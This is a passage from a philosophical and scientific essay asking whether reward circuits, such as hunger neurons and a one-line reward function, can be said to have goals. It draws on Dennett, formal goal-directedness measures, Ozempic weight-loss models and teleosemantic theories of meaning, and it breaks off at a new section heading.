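Suppose the desired state is 10 units of food and 10 of water, and an animal has 4 of food and 7 of water. It is 6 units short of food and 3 short of water, so its straight-line distance from the target is √(6² + 3²) = 6.7. Two units of food would reduce the distance to 5.0, and the reward is the size of that reduction, 1.7. Two units of water would reduce the distance only to 6.1, for a reward of 0.6. Once the animal has reached the target, two more units of food would take it 2 units away, so the reward would be –2. This explains why food stops being pleasant once one has eaten enough.

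A reward circuit like this would have a target in a fairly exact sense, since the number 10 has to be stored somewhere. But the circuit would only measure the distance to that target. Like a thermostat without a heater, it couldn't reduce the distance itself, because the learner chooses the actions.

It is unclear how much of real reward works this way. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* acknowledges that the theory assumes a fixed set point and covers only rewards linked to a regulatory system, which excludes company and novelty. Saccharin is also hard for the theory to explain, because it is rewarding but brings the body no closer to having enough energy, though a defender could say that the brain treats sweetness as an estimate of future calories.

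Byrnes objects more generally that people can describe any pleasure as the correction of a shortage. Eating might correct a shortage of sugar, but a beautiful view would have to correct a shortage of beautiful views, and heroin a shortage of heroin. If every reward counts as proof of a set point, no observation could disprove the theory, and we can't use it to identify which circuits have targets.

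### Ozempic as a lasting disturbance

Semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, is a useful test because people take it for months or years, which makes it a lasting disturbance like the doubled leak. If the hunger system keeps weight near a certain level, it should push harder toward eating as the drug lowers weight.

The drug imitates the gut hormone GLP-1. Salinas, Paulsen and colleagues found that the drug reaches the brainstem directly and that it reduced food intake and weight without lowering energy use. A team at Rutgers University traced a related pathway from the hypothalamus to the brainstem, whose cells carry many GLP-1 receptors. When the researchers activated the pathway with light, well-fed mice stopped eating. When they silenced it or deleted the receptor, the mice gained weight. Fasting weakened the pathway, which suggests that a lack of food normally weakens one of the signals to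 stop eating.

The drug can therefore reduce eating without first silencing the AgRP neurons, which did not respond when Beutler and colleagues injected mice with GLP-1. Over months of treatment, AgRP activity should rise, because leptin lowers it and leptin falls as a person loses fat. That would increase hunger and oppose the drug's effect. The prediction is reasonable, but recordings from mice over minutes or hours can't confirm it for a person who has been on Ozempic for a year.

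For appetite as a whole, there are better figures. Hall (2023), in *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau after Calorie Restriction, GLP-1 Receptor Agonism*, fitted a mathematical model to the average weights of people in trials. Its main equation is:

change in daily calories eaten = –P + k × kilograms lost

P is the strength of the treatment, and k is how much appetite grows with each kilogram lost. Without treatment, Hall puts k at 95 kilocalories a day per kilogram. In the best fit for semaglutide, P rose to 1,300 kilocalories a day and k was only 49. So people eat much less at first, but by the time they have lost 10 kilograms, their increased appetite has raised intake again by about 490 kilocalories a day. In the simulation, weight stops falling after about 24 months.

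The body also burns about 25 kilocalories a day less for each kilogram lost, so weight loss should stop at roughly 1,300 / (49 + 25), or nearly 18 kilograms, when eating and energy use balance. If k had stayed at 95, the loss would have been about 11 kilograms. The feedback is quite strong, but it does not bring the person back to the original weight. It behaves like the tank that settled at 80, which may or may not contain a set point.

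Semaglutide is also an imperfect test of the feedback, because the drug seems to weaken the feedback as well as reduce eating. Hall inferred this from weights, because there were no measurements of food intake on semaglutide to check the model against. Deliberate dieting is a better test. In a two-year trial of calorie restriction, k was estimated at 82, close to its usual value, and the simulated rise in eating closely matched the measured one.

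People often regain weight when a treatment ends, which doesn't prove that the body has a set point, although many think it does. The last row of the table shows that even the plain tank goes back to 100 when someone repairs the leak.

The hunger system opposes the weight loss Ozempic causes, but only through fixed routes. Its AgRP neurons have no known input that distinguishes the drug from a diet or a famine. A friend who wanted you to eat more, by contrast, might notice the weekly injections and hide the pen. If hunger makes a patient skip a dose, it is because the patient knows what the injections do.

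### Would it act differently if its outputs had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, proposes a stricter test. It defines an agent as a system that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly stops water very well, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

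Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. The mouse chooses left or right, and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it goes right and 0.30 if it goes left. The experimenters then change the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way three-quarters of the time, which makes left the better choice, with a 0.70 chance. A mouse that has had time to learn about the new ice will switch to going left, which is the evidence that its choices depend on their effects.

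The test can also show what the mouse wants. The mouse stops adjusting to the ice when its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

The thermostat, which passed the 1943 test, fails this one. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat switches the cooler on when the room is cold, the room gets colder, and the cooler stays on. The thermostat corrects for an open window because its designer allowed for heat loss, but it can't correct for a change in what its output does.

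The line `reward = 1 if sugar_detected else 0` fails the test for the same reason. If a bug in the learner reversed the effect of reward, so that actions followed by a 1 became less likely, the robot would learn to avoid sugar, but the line would still return 1 whenever the sensor detected some. The engineer passes the test, because they would notice the robot avoiding sugar and either fix the bug or change the 1 to -1.

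In a case like this, Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known that the heater would cool the room. Similarly, they consider a reinforcement learning system an agent during training, but usually not the finished policy, because it no longer adapts. They add that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

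By the same reasoning, hunger neurons pass the test if we include natural selection. If activity in AgRP neurons had made animals eat less, animals with that wiring would have starved more often, and the wiring would have changed over many generations. But spoons also pass if we include the people who make them, since people would make spoons differently if soup were solid. Including the creation process shows only that something shaped the circuit for its effects, and gives us no reason to say that the circuit adapts to them on its own.

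If a surgeon could rewire an adult animal's AgRP neurons so that their activity suppressed eating, the animal would lose weight, its leptin would fall and its ghrelin would rise. Given what is known about their inputs, the neurons would then become more active and the animal would eat even less, like the thermostat with the cooler. This is a thought experiment, and slow changes elsewhere in the brain might rescue the animal. Mice that lose their AgRP neurons as newborns grow up almost normally. The developing brain can therefore adapt to some very large disturbances, but the AgRP neurons can't be responsible for that adaptation, because they are gone.

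Kenton and colleagues point out that the causal test's result depends on which variables the model includes, a limitation that matters for hunger in particular. If the model leaves out the system's actual goal, the test identifies one of that goal's causes as the goal instead. For example, if a model of a mouse included eating but not energy reserves, the test could identify eating as the goal, while a fuller model might show that eating was only a means of getting enough energy.

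### Two laboratory tests for goal-directed action

Psychologists can use a *devaluation* test to find out whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenters then make the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing them with illness. They return the rat to the lever but give it no pellets, so that it can't learn anything new from pressing. The rat should press less straight away if it was pressing to get pellets, but if it presses as much as before, the pressing is a habit. The same rat can press for the pellets early in training and out of habit after a lot of practice.

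The other test, which psychologists call *contingency degradation*, breaks the link between action and outcome. Suppose each press used to have a one-in-ten chance of bringing a pellet, and no pellets came otherwise. The experimenters now deliver free pellets as well, so that a pellet is just as likely when the rat does nothing. The pellets are as good as ever, but pressing no longer makes them more likely, so a rat that acts on the effects of pressing should press less. This test resembles the change to the ice in the causal test, whereas devaluation resembles a change to the cheese.

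Juechems and Summerfield complain that researchers studying devaluation have mostly examined how animals learn which action leads to which food, and have said little about how fullness lowers a food's worth. Circuits such as the AgRP neurons may be part of the explanation. These neurons go quiet when a mouse has eaten its fill, but this isn't the same as passing a devaluation test, as the rat does, because fullness is one of their inputs. They respond to it directly, as a thermostat responds to a warm room, without estimating what their own activity would achieve.

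The experiment in which rats suddenly gnawed the salt lever is closer to devaluation, except that the outcome became more valuable instead of less. But the salt had come whether or not the rats touched the lever, so the experiment shows that need changes how strongly a cue attracts rats, not that the rats chose to gnaw to get salt.

### The hunger neurons and the line of code

The sugar-detecting line fails all of these tests. It has no target amount of sugar, so it returns the same 1 for the thousandth gram as for the first, and no shortage raises the reward. It would return the same numbers if sugar became poisonous to the robot or if the learner stopped using the reward. The robot may learn to find sugar behind new obstacles, but the learner, not the line, makes that correction.

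AgRP neurons are a better candidate for a circuit that corrects for disturbances. They form a feedback loop with the gut, body fat and the animal's eating, and the loop opposes energy loss from fasting, dieting and probably Ozempic. By the 1943 standard, the loop behaves purposefully, whether or not it has a set point. The neurons themselves respond to signs of an energy shortage, and there is no evidence that they would change that response if it stopped leading to food. They help to correct the shortage, but "they want you to eat" is a stronger claim if it means that they would find another way to get you to eat when the usual one failed.

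## Does a goal predict the circuit better than a list of its responses?

Even if the hunger neurons are not flexible, saying that they want you to eat may still be a quick way to predict what they will do.

### Dennett's intentional stance

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what something will do. One is to work from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Another is to assume it will work as designed, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. The third, the *intentional stance*, is to treat the thing as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those desires. For example, a chess computer won't take your knight if it "knows" that it would then lose a rook.

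The stance can be very powerful for predicting behavior. Dennett imagines a woman on the phone saying that her caller will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, then asking the caller to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. Martians who could track every particle could make the same prediction, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way.

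Although the stance also seems to work on furniture, Dennett argues that it gives us no new predictions there. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and it does stay there. But we already knew it would, and we picked the belief and the desire to fit.

For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and there is nothing more to having them. Anyone can adopt the stance towards anything, but whether it predicts well is an objective matter. *Real Patterns* (1991) explains this with a picture of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If "five black bars, with these exceptions" takes fewer, the bars are a real pattern, even if the picture is noisy. In the same way, a goal is real if it shortens the description of what a system does.

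Two descriptions might predict a circuit's behaviour equally well. Dennett imagines two people who predict a woman's behaviour from different accounts of what she believes and wants. Their predictions differ in some important cases, but over the years they are right equally often. In Dennett's view, no deeper fact would make one account the true one. The philosopher Jerry Fodor disagrees, because he takes beliefs to be things in the head, like cells or viruses. On his view, a circuit might not have a goal even if that goal predicted its behaviour well.

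### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if we describe it by its responses to inputs, and an *agent* if we describe it by what it optimises. Given a record of what the system did, the probability that it is an agent is:

P(agent) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

M_d is the probability of the recorded behaviour under the device descriptions taken together, and M_g is its probability under the agent descriptions taken together. The formula assumes that the two kinds of description were equally likely to begin with.

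To calculate M_d in their experiments, Orseau and colleagues group the record by situation. The device description starts with no information about how the system responds in each situation and learns this from the record. It predicts well if the system always responds to a situation in the same way, but each extra situation makes its overall prediction worse, because it has to learn that response from scratch.

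M_g starts from a list of possible goals. For each goal, the researchers work out the best action at every step. The agent description predicts that action, allowing for a rate of mistakes that is also estimated from the record. M_g is the average over all the goals, so a longer list gives each one less weight.

They tested the formula on a triangle moving through a maze that contained four coloured balloons. The device description had 24 situations, defined by the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. The agent description had four possible goals, one for each balloon.

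| Path of the triangle | P(agent) |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 0.00 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 1.00 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 1.00 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to the green one | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

Most of these results match what a person would say, but two need careful interpretation. Both descriptions predicted the random path badly, and the device description was only slightly better, so a low P(agent) doesn't mean that a list of responses predicts well. For the path that switched balloons, the device description would have predicted much better than the agent description if the researchers hadn't let the agent change its goal midway.

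### The line of code as an agent

We can apply the same formulas to the line of code `reward = 1 if sugar_detected else 0`. Suppose it receives 50 inputs with sugar and 50 without, and always returns 1 for sugar and 0 otherwise.

The device description has two situations to learn. In each, it assigns the first output a probability of 1/2. As the same output recurs, its probability rises to 2/3, then 3/4, and so on up to 50/51. The product of these fractions is 1/51, so for the two situations together, M_d = 1/51 × 1/51 = 1/2601.

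For the agent description, take four possible goals: pay for sugar, always pay, never pay, and pay on every second step. "Pay for sugar" fits all 100 steps, so by the same reasoning it gives the record a probability of 1/101. The other three fit about half the steps, and their probabilities are small enough to ignore. Averaging over four goals gives M_g = 1/4 × 1/101 = 1/404, so:

P(agent) = (1/404) / (1/2601 + 1/404) = 0.87

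If the observer had started with 100 possible goals and only "pay for sugar" had fitted, M_g would be 1/10,100 and P(agent) would be 0.20, even though the code is the same in both cases. The two descriptions would be equally probable with about 26 possible goals.

How the observer sorts the inputs matters just as much. If the observer also notes whether the light was on, which makes no difference to the code, there are now four situations with 25 inputs each, and M_d falls to (1/26)⁴, or about 1 in 457,000. Even with 100 goals, P(agent) is then 0.98.

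A longer record doesn't solve the problem. With two situations, 100 goals and 5,000 inputs of each kind, P(agent) is 0.96. The goal description does better because it uses one error rate for both kinds of input, whereas the device description needs a separate estimate for each response.

Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge. The example also suggests that a high P(agent) can mean very little. We learn nothing about the line from "pay for sugar" that we couldn't learn from its two responses, so the 0.87 is no reason to think that the line wants anything.

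### Goals that fit any behaviour

The maze experiments worked partly because the researchers chose four sensible goals by hand. If we allow any goal, we can find one to fit any behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) reports a proof that, for every deterministic system, some combination of goal and beliefs makes its actual behaviour uniquely the best. We only have to suppose the system believes that doing anything else would make success impossible. For example, we could suppose that a rock has a goal and believes it will never achieve it unless it lies still. So the mere fact that some goal fits a circuit is no evidence that the circuit is an agent.

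A natural reply is to penalize goals for their length. In their general theory, Orseau and colleagues suggest halving a goal's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down. A goal that spells out every action would be about as long as the list of actions, so it would have no advantage over the list. This is Dennett's answer to the lectern in mathematical form. It is a good answer in principle, but the exact penalty is hard to justify. If device descriptions also lose weight for slow calculation, while agent descriptions lose none for planning, Orseau and colleagues worry that everything could look like an agent. They suggest doubling the penalty on goals, but only as an example, and no principle justifies that number.

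A goal that any outcome would satisfy is less of a problem. Because it fits every action, the formula gives them all equal probability, and the goal predicts no better than guessing.

The formula also models mistakes crudely, as random slips. An average chess player who loses to a grandmaster still wants to win, but makes predictable mistakes, such as overlooking the same kind of trap. To predict those moves, we need to know what the player fails to see as well as what the player wants.

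MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take a different approach to the problem of goals tailored to fit a system's behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), lets the researcher choose goals that concern something outside the system's actions. The score is how much better a goal predicts the system's choices than random guessing does. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. In natural-logarithm units, the goal's predictions score –0.50 on average and guessing scores –0.69, so MEG is –0.50 – (–0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

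The sugar line's score then depends heavily on which outcome we choose. It gets the maximum if the outcome is the number it returns, as any system that involves no chance can. It gets 0 if the outcome is how much sugar the robot eats after training, because by then the line no longer affects what the robot eats.

During training, the line does affect how much sugar the robot later eats. In a simple model, it always returns the number that leads to more sugar, so it again gets the maximum score. But the score would be no lower if a bug reversed the effect of reward, because MEG scores always making the worst choice as highly as always making the best. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases. They also suggest that interventions, as in the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, might separate true goals from ones that only happen to predict well in familiar conditions,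 which would help in cases like the sugar line.

### Does it all depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that a system is an agent only relative to choices the observer makes. The observer has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and which variables to use when working out what caused an action. The observer also has to decide which goals are meaningful, because a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. The last choice is what counts as adapting. A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, which might count, but the rule never changes.

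Abel and colleagues are right that these choices matter, as the sugar example shows, but that doesn't make every answer equally good. A car's speed also depends on what we measure it against, but once we choose the road, the speed is a matter of fact. Someone who says that the hunger neurons want the animal to eat has already chosen a boundary and a goal, and we can check how well that goal predicts what those neurons do. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible way to choose between frames, but leave open which principle is best.

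Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Part of their argument is that goals are hard to specify. A mouse that runs towards some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and we could keep dividing these goals forever. They also point out that if there is no cheese, a mouse looking for it may behave just like one that is wandering.

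However, we can often test such differences. To find out whether the mouse wants that particular piece of cheese, we can swap it for another. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, but this is true of most scientific claims. The argument is a good reason to state the goal precisely before measuring anything, but a weaker reason to think there is nothing to measure.

### Measures that look beyond behaviour

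Other researchers have tried to separate wanting something from being able to get it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how readily a model uses the abilities it has when a task requires them. Most of the models tested did not use their abilities fully.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) measure how goal-directed a policy is without having to name its goal. They compare two ways of arriving at a policy: choosing a reward function at random and finding a policy that is nearly the best for it, or choosing a policy at random. The more likely the first way is to produce a policy, relative to the second, the more goal-directed they consider it. In small artificial worlds with ten states, the best clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state, which goal-directed policies tended not to do.

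They also trained a classifier on the internal activity of language models. It could distinguish models that had learned from feedback on a single word-piece in each text from models that had learned from feedback on every word-piece, even when the models had trained on a different set of maths problems. The type of training therefore leaves a trace inside the model, but calling that trace a goal requires further argument.

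*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The researchers had a language model navigate a grid to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the grid did not significantly affect its performance, as we would expect if the model was aiming at the goal. But when the grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the model had a second goal or was just distracted. The researchers therefore looked inside the model and found a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map.

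Some definitions of a goal don't involve prediction. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to assess AI agents, describes a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari whose lowest level is for systems that only react and have no representation of a goal. The sugar line belongs at that level. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) call a system goal-directed if it maintains itself in ways that favour its own survival. A mouse does this with the help of its hunger neurons, but the sugar line does nothing to maintain itself.

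### How well a goal predicts the hunger neurons

A goal is most useful when the mechanism is unknown or too complicated to use. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network only reacts to the position on the board, and a full description of it would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

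For AgRP neurons, we can compare the goal's predictions with the results of experiments that Chen, Beutler, Krashes and their colleagues have already done. Suppose someone who had never seen the results assumed that the neurons "want the animal to have enough energy" and are active when it has too little.

| Test | What the goal suggests | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar, fat or protein into the stomach, with equal calories | Similar falls in activity | Similar falls |
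| Calorie-free sucralose into the stomach | No change | No change |
| Switching the neurons on | The animal eats more and saves energy | It did both |
| Food that a hungry mouse can see but hasn't eaten | Activity stays high | Activity fell within seconds |
| An injection of ghrelin, the hunger hormone | No change, as the animal is no shorter of energy | Activity rose by 71% |
| An injection of cholecystokinin, a gut hormone | No change, as the animal has gained no energy | Activity fell |

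The goal predicts fairly well for such a short description, and better than "they want you to eat", which gives no reason to expect the animal to save energy. A researcher could have used the goal to choose experiments before anyone had recorded from these neurons.

The goal predicts the circuit's responses poorly when a drug or artificial sweetener separates a signal from what it normally indicates. Injected ghrelin acts like ghrelin released during a fast, even though the animal has not lost any energy. In Cassano and colleagues' study, active AgRP neurons made mice drink more saccharin, which has no calories and so can't serve the goal of getting energy. The goal correctly predicts the response to sucralose in the stomach only because the gut's signals to these neurons depend on calories rather than sweetness. We could better predict the effect of a new drug or sweetener by finding out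 which of the listed inputs it affects.

We could keep the goal description by adding false beliefs to it. Perhaps ghrelin makes the neurons "believe" the animal is starving, and the sight of food makes them "believe" it is about to eat. Dennett allows false beliefs, but thinks each one needs a special explanation. Here the explanation would be that ghrelin raises the neurons' activity and the sight of food lowers it, and both responses are already on the list. Once we add a belief for every exception, the goal description is longer than the list and predicts nothing extra.

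*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests that a goal is useful when it groups cases that no single mechanism groups. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. "It wants food" covers all of these, and probably no single mechanism covers exactly these cases. The mice that Krashes and colleagues watched working and searching for food clearly meet this condition. AgRP neurons meet it to some extent, because their inputs range from stomach hormones to the sight of chocolate, and most of these inputs relate to energy. But only a few inputs are known, and researchers have measured the effect of each one, so for most purposes the list now predicts these neurons' activity better than the goal does.

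The sugar line has one input and two responses, so there is little for a goal to summarize. Saying that the line "wants sugar" can still mislead us, because it suggests that the line will return 0 for saccharin even if the sensor reacts to saccharin.

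## What was the circuit selected to do, and what do its signals represent?

When the robot's sensor reacts to saccharin and the line of code returns 1, every part behaves as its input-output description predicts. We can call that 1 a mistake only if we have a standard that the circuit's behaviour can fail to meet. Many philosophers look for that standard in the circuit's history.

### What a part is for

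In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is a result it produces that also explains why it is there. By this definition, the heart's function is to pump blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a case that the definition gets wrong. A man grips a pole, and an electric current running through him stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current flow, and the current explains why he is still gripping, so by Wright's definition the function of his grip is to let the current flow.

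Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid this result by requiring a process of selection. On their accounts, a part's function is roughly what earlier parts of its kind did that caused selection to keep them. Because this definition concerns the past, a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping.

By this standard, AgRP neurons very probably have the function of making an animal eat more and use less energy when its supply is low. The evidence is indirect, since nobody observed the selection, but the neurons' effects fit together well and adult mice may starve without them. The case is weaker for some individual effects. Lower sensitivity to pain might have spread because it let hungry animals look for food despite injuries, or it might be a by-product, like the thumping of the heart.

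Robert Cummins offered a rival account in 1975 that doesn't depend on history. He defines a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the whole system, and the person analysing the system chooses the capacity. A physiologist explaining how mice survive a famine will say that AgRP neurons function to increase eating. A researcher studying how mice get fat in a cage full of chow can say, just as correctly, that they function to add fat.

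Cummins's account suits explanations of how a mechanism works, but it has trouble explaining malfunction. Neurons that can't fire contribute nothing to either capacity, so they seem to have no function that they fail to perform. Some philosophers reply that biology can do without the idea of malfunction. Others say that a part malfunctions when it works in a statistically unusual way. But if an infection silenced the AgRP neurons of most of the world's mice, their silence would be a malfunction even though it was statistically normal.

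### Having a function without having a goal

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, treats functions and goals as two different ways for an activity to meet or miss a standard. A heart can pump well or badly because pumping is its function, whereas a glacier can't move correctly or incorrectly. But the heart is not an agent and has no goals. A thing needs only the right kind of history to have a function, so even something completely inflexible can have one.

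Functions and desires also fail under different conditions. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, argues that the function specific to a part is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. If the lungs put no oxygen into the blood, the body suffers, but the heart has still performed its own function. Similarly, if a mouse starves in an empty cage while its AgRP neurons fire strongly, those neurons have not failed, but a desire for the mouse to have energy would go unsatisfied.

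So we can use the function of each part to identify which one is faulty. If the mouse's fat cells stopped making leptin, the AgRP neurons would be too active for an animal with plenty of fat, but the fat cells would be the faulty part. If the neurons stayed quiet through a long fast although all their inputs were normal, the neurons would be faulty, even if the mouse ate anyway.

We can't find a part's function just by looking at what it usually achieves. Papineau notes that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, yet fertilisation is still their function.

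### Functions that come from an engineer

Natural selection gives neurons their function, but an engineer wrote the line `reward = 1 if sugar_detected else 0`, so its function has to come from the engineer's intention. Similarly, the function of a computer's trackpad is to move the cursor because its designer intended it to.

Suppose the engineer wants a robot that refills the sugar jars in a bakery. Rewarding it for finding saccharin is then a failure, though by Papineau's reasoning the sensor is at fault, since the line itself is only supposed to turn a true value into a 1. If someone copies the line into a robot that mops up sticky spills, a reward for saccharin is correct, even though the code is the same and only the intentions have changed.

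Functions of this kind can't explain how code could mean anything by itself, because they depend on an engineer's thought about sugar, and that thought already has a meaning. For this reason, the philosopher Nicholas Shea mostly sets such cases aside in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), which presents one of the main recent theories of content. Rupert's response to the book, also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2021), summarises Shea's position.

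### A mouse with no ancestors

Basing functions on history has the odd consequence that two identical circuits can differ in function. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, the molecules form an exact copy of an adult mouse. (Philosophers usually tell this story about a human, whom they call Swampman.) The copy gets hungry, and its AgRP neurons make it eat. But nothing that earlier neurons did explains why these neurons exist, so on Millikan's and Neander's accounts they have no function. If they stopped firing, that wouldn't even count as a malfunction on these accounts, although a vet would treat it as one.

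Butlin similarly accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. Shea's theory makes this kind of result less strange, because a part can also get its function from what it has done to keep its own system going. On that view, the swamp mouse's hunger neurons would acquire a function once they had helped to keep it alive, whereas on Cummins's account they would have one immediately.

The swamp mouse would behave just like an ordinary mouse. So if we already had a complete description of how a circuit responds, learning its function wouldn't improve our predictions. We would instead learn why the circuit exists and when it is failing.

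### How a signal gets its meaning

The word "wants" may also imply that one of the circuit's signals stands for an outcome. The simplest theory of what signals stand for, that they mean whatever causes them, can't explain mistakes. Suppose you see crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. On this theory, your thought means "cat or crumpled paper", so you made no mistake. Similarly, if both sugar and saccharin set off a taste signal, it means "sugar or saccharin" and is never wrong.

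*Teleosemantics* is a family of theories that explain meaning in terms of function. Papineau introduces it with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They look up when they hear the eagle call. Looking up helps a monkey survive if there is an eagle about, so the call means "eagle", even if the callers often give it for clouds and aeroplanes. The call may even be false most of the time, because looking up needlessly does much less harm than missing a real eagle.

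The general account needs a *producer*, which sends a signal, and a *user*, which responds to it. The user's response is supposed to achieve some end, and the signal means whatever condition would make the response succeed. In the alarm-call example, the producer and user are different monkeys, but they can also be two parts of one brain.

Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, distinguish signals that report how things are from signals that direct their user to do something. A direction can go unfulfilled but, unlike a report, it cannot be false. Simple signals usually do both. The eagle call reports an eagle and directs the listener to look up. Millikan calls such signals "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the Doctor Dolittle animal with a head at each end.

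A reward signal seems to be of this double kind. Its user, the learner, responds by making the last action more likely. Repeating an action helps an animal eat only if the action tends to bring food. By the general recipe, the signal therefore reports something like "what you just did brings food" and directs the learner to make that action more likely.

The reward signal represents the action as bringing sugar, which is not quite what people mean when they say that a circuit wants sugar. Suppose syrup drips from a shelf into a mouse's mouth while the mouse is scratching its ear. The signal makes the mouse scratch more, but no more syrup comes. What the signal represented was false, even though there was sugar on the mouse's tongue, because scratching doesn't bring sugar.

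The direction is about the learner, which fulfills it by making the action more likely, even if the mouse never finds sugar again.

### Shea's argument about prediction errors

Many neuroscientists think dopamine neurons signal reward prediction error rather than reward itself, although the evidence is disputed. In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), Shea argues that such a signal represents something about another representation.

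This requires a signal to concern the content of a representation, as Shea claims prediction errors do. For example, a remark that the price on a tag is lower than last week concerns the tag's content, while a remark that the tag came out of a dot-matrix printer concerns only its ink and paper.

Suppose a rat can turn left or right in a maze, and its estimate of the reward for turning left is 0.4. It turns left and gets a reward of 1. The prediction error is 1 – 0.4 = +0.6, and with a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.46. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

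1. The estimate is a representation. The rat uses it to choose where to turn, and it is accurate if turning left brings a reward of 0.4 on average.
2. The error signal also has a user, the process that revises the estimate up or down in proportion to the signal.
3. This process does its job only if the estimate really differs from the latest reward in that direction and by that amount.
4. A signal of +0.6 is therefore correct only if the reward is 0.6 higher than the content of the estimate.
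5. If the correctness of a signal depends on the content of another representation, the signal represents something about that representation.

Shea views the signal as a pushmi-pullyu representation, which both describes how far the estimate is from the latest reward and directs the learner to revise the estimate accordingly.

A prediction error does not mean that the estimate is wrong. If there is sugar on the left in 40% of trips, an estimate of 0.4 is exactly right, but the error is still +0.6 on every trip with sugar and –0.4 on every trip without. These signals are all correct, and they cancel out over time because 0.4 × 0.6 – 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.

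To learn that rewards in the maze have changed, the rat needs a signal that depends on its own estimate. A sceptic could reply that +0.6 means only that turning left just gave 0.6 more reward than it usually does, which is a fact about the maze. The two readings agree as long as the rat's estimate is accurate. But suppose the experimenters start putting sugar on the left in 90% of trips while the estimate is still 0.4. If the signal gave the difference between each reward and the new average of 0.9, the errors would be +0.1 on nine trips out of ten and –0.9 on the tenth. They would cancel out, and the estimate would stay at 0.4 for ever.

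The sceptic might say instead that the signal compares the reward with an average of past rewards that gives recent ones more weight. In a simple learner, this average and the estimate are normally equal. But if noise in the brain shifted the estimate from 0.4 to 0.7, the rat would need a signal that corrected the estimate of 0.7, whatever its past rewards had been. Shea's reading also covers this case.

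The first step of the argument is more vulnerable. A circuit could subtract one level of activity from another without either level representing anything, and then the error signal would not be about anything either. Radical enactivists, who think cognitive science should give up on representations, would probably say that this is all reward circuits do.

*From Fly Detectors to Action Control* (2022) argues, in reply to the enactivists, that research on movement using reinforcement learning can be interpreted as involving representations. In slides on reinforcement learning and motivation, de Font Reaulx goes further and cites converging evidence that minds have simple representations of expected value, which guide behaviour. The estimate of 0.4 is a fairly good candidate for such a representation, since the rat uses it to choose and it can be too high or too low. But we don't necessarily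 need a representational interpretation just because one is possible.

Pain and Mann extend Shea's argument to predictive processing, a theory on which the whole brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and passes on the errors. They treat the simple reward learner as a special case that makes only one kind of prediction. They also say it isn't settled whether brains work this way, so their conclusion about these other error signals depends on the theory being correct.

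If Shea is right, a dopamine burst means that the reward was larger than the learner estimated and that the learner should raise its estimate, rather than simply "get sugar".

### Does the sugar signal mean "sweet" or "calories"?

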